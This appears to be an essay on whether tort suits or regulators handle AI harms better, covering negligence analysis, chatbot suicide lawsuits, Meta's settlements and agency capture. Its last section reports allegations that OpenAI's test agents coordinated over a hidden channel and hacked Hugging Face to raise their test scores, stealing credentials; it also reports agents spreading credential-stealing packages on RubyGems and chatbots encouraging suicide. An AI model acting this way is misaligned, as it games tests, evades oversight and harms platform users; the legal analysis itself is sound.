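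He also considered the collision and the sinking separately. A bargee on board could not have stopped the *Anna C* from drifting away, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the ropes. But a bargee would have found the hole and called for the pumps. Conners could therefore recover all of its loss from the collision but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Jurors rarely see the formula. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that judges in California tell them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The evidence they hear usually can't be reduced neatly to three numbers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts look to earlier decisions and expert opinion, and treat a breach of a safety statute,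 or of the industry's own safety standards, as strong evidence of negligence. The formula is still useful because applying it requires deciding what belongs in B, a question that is easy to miss when relying on those sources.

### A filter for the medical model

The invented medical service described earlier has 10 million users and in one year prevents 1,000 deaths and causes 100. Suppose its maker could add a filter that blocks low-confidence answers and instead shows a notice that the service cannot help. The filter would cost $200 million a year and prevent 40 of the 100 deaths the service causes. At $10 million a life, preventing those 40 deaths is worth $400 million.

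For the average user, the cost of the filter, B, is $20. The filter removes a 4 in 1,000,000 chance of death, so the expected harm it prevents, P × L, is $40. Because the filter costs half as much as that harm, the maker's failure to include it looks negligent.

However, some of the uncertain answers were correct, so the filter also blocks advice that would have averted 60 deaths, a loss valued at $600 million. If the court adds that loss to the burden, the result reverses.

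| What the court counts as the burden | Burden | Harm prevented | Leaving the filter out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's cost | $200 million | $400 million | Negligent |
| The maker's cost and the lost advice | $800 million | $400 million | Reasonable |

On the fuller count, the filter would cost $200 million and leave 20 more people dead each year.

Many courts may well stop at the first row. Perry (2023) points out in *Harmful Precautions* that the conventional formula compares the cost of a precaution *to the defendant* with the other party's expected loss. The 60 deaths fall into neither category. Perry found very few signs that judges will consider the harm a precaution does to others, although Judge Richard Posner mentioned the problem in passing more than two decades earlier. In one of Perry's examples, editors at a news platform who hold back unconfirmed details about an alleged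 swindler are less likely to defame an innocent person, but a real swindler may find more victims.

In *Offsetting Risks*, Porat (2007) describes a similar mismatch, in which someone makes a careless choice that increases one risk by 500 and reduces another by 400. The choice adds only 100 to the total risk, but courts impose liability for the 500 and give no credit for the 400. The maker of the medical service is in an even stranger position, because leaving out the filter reduces total deaths. If a court ignores the 60 lives saved, the maker could owe $400 million for a decision that saved 20 people on balance. It would do better financially to spend $200 million on the filter, even though 20 more people would die on balance. The families of the 60 would have trouble suing over the filter, since courts seldom make anyone pay for declining to give advice.

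A good defence lawyer would stress that the same users face both risks. In Perry's example, the people editors might defame are mostly different from the people a swindler might rob. Here, any user who asks about a symptom could be one of the 40 or one of the 60, and nobody knows which in advance. For each such user, the filter removes a 4 in 1,000,000 chance of death and adds a 6 in 1,000,000 chance. A company that cared only about its own users would leave the filter out. A jury could accept this argument without weighing the claimant's interests against those of strangers.

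The maker would also need a statistical study to prove the 60, and the claimant's expert would attack every assumption in it.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks that negligence law can account for such losses. In one of his examples, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. If it has to pay only when its decision to answer was unjustified, its interests match society's. That holds only if the court considers the benefit to people the answers help, which Perry's findings suggest is far from certain.

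Judges can protect a useful activity more crudely by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care, partly on the ground that liability would have bad consequences for the community. Such a ruling would let the service keep running without a harmful filter, but it would also defeat claims where the maker had skipped a cheap precaution that would have caused no deaths.

Even a correct verdict can leave victims to bear their own losses. If the jury decides that leaving out the filter was reasonable, the 40 families receive nothing. This seems to be why Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the Hand formula. A defendant that takes every precaution the formula requires can impose the remaining risk on other people without paying for it.

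### One precaution or the whole activity

The family could also have argued that the company should never have offered medical advice, but courts usually avoid that question. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

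Economists say the first set of questions concerns the level of care and the second concerns the level of activity. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a truck driver takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Every extra mile adds to the risk for pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing the longer route.

Courts keep to the narrower question for several reasons. A claimant needs to prove only one failure, and proving that a driver was texting is easier than proving that a journey was pointless. Some scholars add that judges are poorly placed to work out how much driving a society should have. Social custom matters too, since most people accept the risks of ordinary driving and would be surprised if a court forbade a scenic route.

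Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. They would ask whether a company had used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all while the science of controlling it was immature. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law fails when a model does something nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, because the court cannot name a precaution the company should have taken. Weil therefore argues for strict liability, under which the family would not need to name one.

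Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He cites a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge, Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks custom does little to help the developer either. People accept the risks of driving, but they have never agreed that a company may release a dangerous system because its behaviour is hard to predict. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's harmful behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; developers have instead argued that their precautions were adequate.

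These precedents show that courts can condemn a release, but they concern extreme products. The medical service prevents ten times as many deaths as it causes, so a claimant would struggle to show that nobody should use it, and the case would probably be about the filter again. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for a model with a large risk to outsiders and modest benefits. Even then, a judge could keep the question from the jury by deciding that it belongs to the legislature, which Ramakrishnan acknowledges judges sometimes do. Developers have not yet tried the defence of unpredictability, but this is weak evidence because few of their cases have got far enough for anyone to know what would work.

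Besides naming a precaution, a claimant must show that it would have prevented the harm. If the developer skipped a month of safety tests, the family must show that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the release. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because nobody can trace how a large model arrived at a particular answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the burden of proof in comparable situations. He also proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, jurors should be allowed to infer that its developer was careless. Courts already allow a similar inference in some accidents that rarely happen without negligence.

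Such a rule would help some families more than others. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a chatbot that invents plainly false medical information from one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The user who mistook a heart attack for indigestion is closer to the second, since doctors sometimes make the same mistake. That user's family would still have to find the missing precaution in the company's records.

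### What a lawsuit brings out

A lawsuit gives the family a way to get those records. During discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. A claimant's lawyer can ask for the messages in which engineers argued about whether to delay a launch, and a judge can punish a company that withholds them. An agency writing a rule, by contrast, often depends on what companies choose to submit.

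Negligence cases are especially good at producing this material because the claimant has to show what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan cites research on American car recalls which found that private lawyers were directly involved in uncovering defects and starting recalls. Other studies he mentions found that companies fear a lawsuit's damage to their reputations more than the money they may have to pay. But he warns that a company has a reason not to run a test, or not to write down what it found, if it expects the results to reach a hostile lawyer.

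Cross-examination can settle a point that documents leave in doubt. In the barge case, the Grace Line, which had chartered the tug, denied responsibility for one of the men who adjusted the ropes. But under cross-examination, the man said that checking such ropes was part of his job, as Hand noted in the Second Circuit's full opinion (1947). The bargee invented a story to explain his absence, and Hand treated it as evidence that the bargee had no excuse.

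Courts can also notice differences between cases that would disappear in an average. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his delusions that she was spying on him. A welfare analysis would probably have recorded the two deaths as a single loss of $20 million. In court, representatives of the two estates sued OpenAI separately, hers in a California state court and his in a federal one. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate, but he refused on April 13, 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that a chatbot might fail to guard against violence towards others without failing in the same way to guard against self-harm.

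If a claim succeeds, a court can also order the defendant to pay the family that was harmed, and sometimes to change the product. An agency, by contrast, can calculate that a warning screen is worth $115 million a year without compensating anyone the software has already hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues see a further advantage for a technology that changes quickly. Judges and jurors decide what care was adequate after seeing what happened, so nobody has to keep a rulebook up to date in advance. But a claim can take years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment.

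### Rulings, verdicts and settlements

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, which leaves judges with few chances to develop the law. A settlement is a contract that can transfer billions of dollars and change a product, but no court has decided that the defendant did anything wrong, and no later judge has to follow it.

Verdicts also create little law, because a jury decides only what happened in one case. A trial judge's ruling on a legal question may persuade other judges, but they are free to disagree. Lower courts must follow a ruling on a question of law only when it comes from an appeals court above them. The main outcomes so far in the chatbot and social media cases are trial rulings, verdicts and settlements.

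| Case | Latest known step | Effect on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Ruling in 2025, settlement in January 2026 | Other judges may follow the ruling |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Complaint and answer in 2025 | None yet |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Complaints in October 2026 | None yet |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Complaint in November 2026 | None yet |
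| KGM's suit against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict in 2026 | Evidence of what similar claims may be worth |
| New Mexico's suit against Meta | Jury verdict and judge's order in 2026 | Evidence of what similar claims may be worth |
| Other states' suits against Meta | Settlement in August 2026 | No precedent |

### The suits over chatbots

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her son died in February 2024 and she sued that October. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims and kept Google in the case. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, but Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design,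 though not in claims about the ideas it expressed.

The ruling suggests that a parent can get around the mushroom encyclopedia case by complaining about design choices, such as a failure to check users' ages, instead of what a chatbot writes. But at that stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's account of the facts was true. The settlement in January 2026, a little under two years after the death, ended the case before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and before an appeals court could review the ruling.

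The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. They accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product and failing to warn them of known dangers. They also allege that Altman brought forward the launch of the model, GPT-4o, to beat Google by a day, compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time.

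OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied that Raine broke the terms of service, had thought about suicide since he was 11, and said he had asked people around him for help without success. In its formal answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI adds that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed.

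If the case reaches a jury, the allegation about the missing months of testing may be the most damaging, but it also shows how hard causation can be to prove. The parents would need to persuade jurors that more testing would have uncovered the problem and changed what ChatGPT wrote to their son. Thubron reports that OpenAI has stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, although a month later it relaxed some other restrictions on conversations about mental health. There is no public report of a verdict or settlement.

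Seven more suits reached California courts in November 2025, and a court there later combined the suit by Adams's estate with about a dozen others against OpenAI. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints, which the states prepared with the same lawyers, share long identical passages and contain many echoes of the earlier claims against Meta. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits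 Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. Each state filed in its own courts, so the eight judges may rule differently.

In a consumer-law suit, a state can seek penalties from a company for misleading the public. Unlike Garcia and the Raines, it does not have to prove how one conversation led to one death, which is the hardest part of the private cases. The Hand test also matters less, because jurors can decide whether an advertisement was misleading without asking what a safer design would have cost or whom it would have helped.

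California sued OpenAI in November over a different kind of harm, the attack on Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report drawing on the news agency AFP. OpenAI replied that it had taken thorough and transparent steps to understand and correct the models' behaviour, and that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab faces.

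Even if OpenAI is right that its competitors have the same problem, the court has to decide only whether OpenAI broke the law, which is a limit of judging one defendant at a time. But the case could reach the question that Weil expects courts to avoid, which is whether a company should run such experiments at all without better containment. The judge may have to consider it because the alleged wrong took place during development, before any customer had the models.

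### The social media cases

The suits against social media companies are several years ahead of those against AI companies, and they are the best available evidence of what this kind of litigation produces. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury deliberated for more than 40 hours before awarding $6 million to a young woman known in court as KGM. The jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for her addiction to social media, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026). She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, more than a decade before the verdict.

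New Mexico's case was larger. The state sued Meta in December 2023, and in March 2026 a jury found that the company had committed thousands of violations, each counted separately towards a $375 million penalty. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm to young people, as Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* reports. The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted AI chatbots and required warnings. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

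Twenty-nine other states had sued Meta together in 2023. Four of them, including California, went to trial first, in Oakland in August 2026, and in the second week Meta agreed to a settlement that covers 48 states. The settlement came about three years after the 29 states sued, but the alleged harm was much older. Meta's own researchers had written in 2019, about seven years before the settlement, that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

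Meta guaranteed $12.7 billion of the $18 billion settlement over ten years. It will owe the other $5.3 billion only if its main competitors adopt similar protections and make comparable payments. The guaranteed part comes to about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* notes that Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the announcement. The four states had planned to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties, so investors may have been relieved. The agreement still needed a court's approval when the parties announced it.

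The product changes are as detailed as a regulation. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend and which does not count private messages
- no access to most features between midnight and 6 a.m. by default
- silence for most notifications overnight and during school hours
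- a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and reminders after 60 and 90 minutes
- hidden "like" counts by default
- stronger checks on users' ages

Teenagers can also choose a feed that shows posts in chronological order, and parents can make it the default. But Meta may keep its personalised recommendations and targeted advertising. Critics told Anadolu that this leaves one of the main causes of the harm in place.

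The judge in New Mexico set a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, while the states that settled accepted two hours with exceptions. The negotiators only had to find terms that both sides preferred to continuing the trial, so nobody had to show that two hours was the right limit. An agency would have had to explain its choice by estimating what teenagers do with the time they get back, including how much of it they spend on TikTok. The negotiators did consider TikTok, since Meta's conditional $5.3 billion gives the states a reason to pursue its competitors.

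The settlement also kept the public from seeing some of the evidence that a trial would have brought out. Mark Zuckerberg was listed as a likely witness in Oakland, and the states' lawyers lost the chance to question him before the jury. Florida's attorney general rejected the deal as too weak and chose to go to trial. School districts also still have about 1,200 active cases. If one of these cases reaches an appeals court, the judges could decide when an addictive design is unlawful, a question that Meta's $18 billion settlement did not resolve.

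## Whose interests reach a court and whose reach an agency

In the Oakland trial, the states' lawyers represented teenagers whom Instagram had allegedly harmed. Teenagers who had found friends or help on Instagram had no lawyer, and only Meta had a reason to speak for them. In the 1980s Peter Huber, a lawyer who had also taught engineering at MIT, argued that courts are unfit to regulate mass-produced technology because the people who benefit from it go unrepresented in this way.

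### Huber's argument for agencies

In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, Huber defines a public risk as one that comes from something companies mass-produce or run centrally. It spreads over many people, who cannot individually understand or control it. Vaccines, food additives, jumbo jets and nuclear power plants all create public risks, and by this definition so does a frontier model with millions of users. Car accidents and falls are private risks, which Huber thinks courts handle well.

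The argument begins with the claim that someone must compare the harm a public risk causes with the harm it averts. A vaccine may injure a few children and protect many more, so a society that counted only the injuries could give up something that makes it safer.

The children the vaccine protects do not sue. They have lost nothing, their parents usually don't know the vaccine made a difference, and lawyers paid a share of damages have no reason to look for them. The manufacturer would gladly describe the benefits in court, but Huber considers it a poor spokesman because it has every incentive to claim benefits "whether or not they exist".

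An agency can act without waiting for a lawsuit. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can compare a new drug with the drugs already on sale. Huber concludes that when an expert agency has approved a public risk after a thorough review, courts should respect the decision, and he complains that they often do the opposite. In one of his examples, a court held a chemical company liable for the label on a can of paraquat, a weedkiller, although the EPA had approved the label and the company could not lawfully change it. He also thinks courts judge new technologies more harshly than old ones.

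The hypothetical medical model, which saves 1,000 people a year and kills 100, is the kind of product Huber wanted to protect. The families of the 100 could sue, and each jury would hear about one death, but none of the people the model saves would appear in court. If the verdicts drove it off the market, the next year's 100 victims would live and 1,000 other people would die. An agency could consider both numbers, license the model and, if courts deferred to its decision, end the lawsuits.

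But a licence would establish only that the model is better than having no model. Suppose that a month after the approval, the maker's engineers found a $1 million fix that would save ten of the 100, and the company ignored it. If courts deferred completely, those ten families could not sue. Gillette and Krier (1990) similarly object in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* that an agency may set a standard that suits the average firm. A firm that could cheaply do better then has no reason to try if meeting the standard ends its liability.

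Huber asks courts to defer to regulators where regulation is thorough, as it is for aircraft and pesticides. He sees some sense in courts deciding independently where regulation is patchy, as it is for consumer products. No US agency licenses frontier models, so for now American courts have very little to defer to, even under his proposal.

### Access bias and process bias

Clayton Gillette and James Krier, American law professors, reply that Huber described how courts treat the claims they hear but left out the many injured people who never bring one. They use "access bias" for the factors that tilt which claims reach court, and "process bias" for the factors that tilt how judges and juries treat those claims. The two biases can combine in four ways.

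| | Courts favour claimants | Courts favour companies |
|---|---|---|
| Suing is easy | Too much deterrence | The biases may offset each other |
| Suing is hard | The biases may offset each other | Too little deterrence |

Huber's complaint belongs in the top left of the table. The law professor William Hines had reached the opposite conclusion in 1966, arguing that private lawsuits did too little to limit water pollution. Both men thought judges were bad at science, but Hines expected this to help polluters and Huber expected it to hurt manufacturers. Gillette and Krier accept, for the sake of argument, Huber's claim that courts favour claimants, but they argue that suing over a public risk is usually hard, which puts such cases in the bottom left.

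Suppose a model gives bad financial advice that costs each of a million users $50. The total loss is $50 million, but no user would hire a lawyer to recover $50. If users discover the loss only after 15 years, the conversations may be gone and the deadline to sue may have passed. Users who consulted several companies' models may be unable to prove whose advice caused the loss. Each user also has a reason to wait for someone else to sue, because a verdict that makes the company fix its model helps every user, including those who paid nothing towards the case.

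A lawyer can get around some of this by combining the claims into a class action and taking a share of the damages. But that share has to cover the lawyer's expenses. Gillette and Krier give the example of a lawyer who expects to spend $500,000 on a case and will receive 25% of any award. The case is worth taking only if the expected award is above $2 million. With a 15% chance of winning $10 million, the expected award is $1.5 million, so the lawyer will turn the family away. Lawyers who take on a large class may also settle for too little, since thousands of scattered clients can't supervise them.

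The best-known suits against AI companies fit this account. Each concerns a death or grave injury, a single company, and a stored conversation that connects the company to the harm. But suing has become easier in at least one respect, because attorneys general have begun to bring cases on behalf of whole states, as they did against Meta and OpenAI. In those cases, residents don't have to find a lawyer or prove a loss large enough to pay for one.

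If many victims never sue, awards that look excessive may bring what a company pays in total closer to the harm it does. Suppose only 20 of the 100 families in the medical example sue, and all of them win. If each family receives $10 million, the maker pays $200 million for $1 billion of harm. Awards five times as large would make it pay the full amount.

Gillette and Krier acknowledge a complication that another law professor, Richard Craswell, pointed out to them. Large awards can make up for missing claims if they fall on careless companies, but courts may also hold careful companies liable by mistake. If careful and careless companies are equally likely to lose in court, and lose the same amount, a company can't reduce its damages by being careful. Large awards and mistaken liability both raise the industry's total damages, but damages encourage care only if careless companies can expect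 to pay more than careful ones.

Gillette and Krier therefore claim only that Huber has not shown that courts deter too much. This seems right. They give persuasive reasons to expect too few claims, but they do not measure how many claims are missing or how far awards exceed losses.

### Proof of benefits

They also dispute Huber's view of defendants. A company can claim benefits for free, but it needs evidence to persuade a court, and the prospect of a large verdict gives it a strong reason to pay for good evidence. The maker of the medical model could commission a study of how many deaths the model prevents, and the families' lawyers and experts would then look for flaws in it. The study might well get closer scrutiny in court than from a busy agency.

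But the maker will pay for the study only if it can affect the verdict. Perry found few signs that courts consider the harm a precaution does to people outside the case, so a judge may rule that the 1,000 prevented deaths are irrelevant. If so, the legal rule excludes the survivors' interests, even if someone more trustworthy than the maker presents them.

Huber's distrust of companies also weakens his case for agencies. He reports that agencies admit they rely mostly on data from the industries they regulate. An agency reviewing the medical model would probably learn about the 1,000 from the same company whose word Huber would not accept in court.

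### The case against agencies

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In Gillette and Krier's account, this can happen without bribery. A few companies with a great deal at stake can easily organise, hire experts and supply officials with information, while millions of people who each face a small chance of harm cannot. An injured person acting alone can file a lawsuit but has almost no way to influence an agency. Companies can also start to shape an agency's plans years before the public notices a danger.

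Frontier AI is prone to capture because a few companies build the models and hold most of the information about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes how this affected incident reporting in the European Union, which requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to its AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The law defines a serious incident so unclearly that OpenAI may not have had to report the RubyGems incident, so what the regulator learned depended on how the company read the law.

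Companies can also try to influence who checks their models. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately among lawmakers, partly because it would let developers pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

Officials can also be too cautious. They are likely to be blamed if they approve a drug that turns out to have terrible side effects, but less likely to be blamed for rejecting one that would have saved lives, because the patients who die rarely learn that it could have helped them. An official worried about blame might refuse to license the medical model, and then the 900 would do no better with an agency than with a jury. Gillette and Krier accept that this happens but expect industry pressure to loosen strict rules over time. That is plausible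 for an industry as rich as AI, though they offer little evidence for it.

Their next objection would apply even to an agency that nobody could influence. Experts tend to measure risk by expected deaths per year. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked lay people to rank the risks of various activities and technologies and to estimate how many people each one killed. Lay people's rankings matched even their own estimates of deaths rather poorly. They also cared about whether they had chosen a risk, whether they could control it, and whether it could kill many people at once.

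The philosopher Douglas MacLean devised a version of Russian roulette that illustrates the difference. Somebody forces six people to play with six six-chamber revolvers and a total of six bullets. These are three of the possible games.

| Game | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that all six die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player fires a revolver with one bullet | 33% | 1 in 46,656 | 1 |
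| The players draw lots for the six revolvers, one fully loaded and five empty | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| One revolver, drawn from the same six, is for everyone | 83% | 17% | 1 |

Suppose there are several games in which each player has a one in six chance of dying, and the last can wipe out the whole group. An analyst who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer one to another, but many people would object strongly to the last. Gillette and Krier conclude that an agency that counts only deaths will tend to accept more catastrophic risk than the public wants. They add that technical training gives officials no authority to settle that disagreement. This is a serious objection to leaving the choice to experts, but it does not follow that courts should make it, because a legislature could tell an agency to give extra weight to catastrophes.

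Gillette and Krier also doubt that experts are as reliable as Huber assumes. When experts have to go beyond their data, they tend to make the same mistakes as other people and to be just as overconfident. Reviewers concluded that a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had understated the uncertainty in its estimate of the chance of a reactor meltdown. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential inquiry, found that the regulator's staff had believed the equipment was too foolproof for anything bad to happen. Regulators of frontier AI would have to rely even more on judgement, because they have fewer serious failures to learn from.

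Gillette and Krier argue that an agency's biases probably all tend towards allowing too much risk, whereas a court's may offset each other. They do not claim that judges would have understood the reactor better, and they admit that much of their argument is speculative. They define "too much" risk as more than the public would accept. Someone who would judge risk by expected deaths instead could accept most of their facts and still prefer agencies.

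### Decisions that affect other decisions

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, doubted courts for a different reason. In an essay published in 1978, after his death, he argued that judges handle some problems badly however clever or fair they are. He called these problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others.

One of Fuller's examples was a collection of paintings that a wealthy woman left to two museums in equal shares. A judge cannot decide on each painting separately, because a museum that receives the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and some other picture more. The museums could solve the problem by bargaining, or a single owner could plan the whole division. A trial works less well because it depends on each side presenting evidence and arguments about a definite question, and here the question changes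 with each painting awarded.

The decision to release a model has much the same structure. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example asks a judge to stop the release of a model that can break into its patient records, and the judge delays the release by six months. The hospital gains time to repair its systems, but other hospitals that planned to use the model to find their own weaknesses have to wait. A rival company may rush out a less carefully tested model to win the waiting customers, and that model may also be able to break into the hospital. If the judge instead allows the release without the model's hacking skills, the rival's best strategy and the model's value to security firms both change. The judge will hear from the hospital and the developer, but probably not from most of the others affected.

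Fuller expected judges in this position to do one of three things. They might issue an order that fails because of effects they did not foresee. They might stop acting like judges by trying out solutions and consulting people outside the case. Or they might replace the problem with a simpler one that a court can resolve. The New Mexico judge who limited teenagers to 90 hours a month on Meta's apps risked the first, since teenagers who reach the limit can switch to TikTok.

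Simplifying the problem is sometimes right. If a statute forbids the release of any model that can break into hospital records without help, the judge only has to find out whether this model can, because the legislature has already made the polycentric choice. Fuller also recognised that problems are polycentric to different degrees, since almost any ruling affects people outside the case once it becomes a precedent.

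An agency has an advantage over a court when it sets one rule for all developers and revises it as they respond. It loses much of that advantage if it decides each licence in a trial-like hearing. Fuller criticised American agencies for allocating air routes and broadcasting licences this way. Even a general rule can have unforeseen effects. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety standard for one firm led another to stop investing in safety.

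### Expertise and independence in 2026

Kevin Frazier, who doubts that judges have the technical knowledge to set norms for AI, is also wary of leaving the job to the states. He argues that developing frontier models is a national matter, and that one state's rules can bind developers and users elsewhere who have no vote there. Few state governments have technical staff to match a large AI company's. Frazier's objections favour a federal rule, but they do not show that the federal government will act expertly or independently.

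The executive branch's conduct in June 2026 was not reassuring. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

The government acted much faster than a court could have in a suit for damages. But a judge who stops a release has to give reasons that the company can challenge on appeal, and an agency making a rule usually has to publish a draft and answer comments. With informal talks, other developers have no clear standard to follow, and users and people at risk have no formal way to object. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe such "presidential regulation"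 as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rulemaking. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. That would probably improve transparency, but the agency would still face the pressures that Gillette and Krier describe.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what deference can mean in practice. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the removal of its products from military systems. LawAI reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, and reviewed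 some of the government's key judgements deferentially. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

Judges usually defer more on national security than on consumer safety, so the case is weak evidence about how courts would treat an ordinary licensing agency. But it illustrates a risk in Huber's proposal, which is that a court deferring to an agency's expertise may also be deferring to a political decision. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

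### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tests both courts and agencies, because the harm was serious and the legal position of almost everyone affected was uncertain. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 22 that its own models were responsible, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *НКО подала в суд на OpenAI из-за взлома Hugging Face* (2026).

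OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, according to a complaint that Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to get data that would raise their test scores. The complaint also alleges that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

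Several groups had reason to complain, but few had a straightforward claim.

| Who | Possible harm | Main obstacle to suing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cost of investigating and repairing the break-in | Few, once it knew who was responsible |
| Its users | Exposure of their data | Proving that it happened and caused a loss |
| The public | Danger of a worse attack | No loss yet |
| Groups that responded to the attack | Staff time and money | Persuading a court that this counts as an injury |

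More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026). These figures measure how many people a worse attack could have reached, not how many this one harmed. Gillette and Krier's account of access bias fits the users and the public well, because each person's expected loss was small or hard to prove.

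Hugging Face had the best claim, but it is not a party to the suit that followed. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called for meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks. In an interview that Townhall (2026) quotes, he said that existing law on cyberattacks works well and that new regulation may be unnecessary. His view depends on somebody enforcing the law, and the victim may have reasons not to. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. KSL's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $13B* notes that Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's lease of a data centre in Ohio. A company that Nvidia is buying would have a financial reason not to weaken OpenAI, though this doesn't prove that the deal affected Hugging Face's decision.

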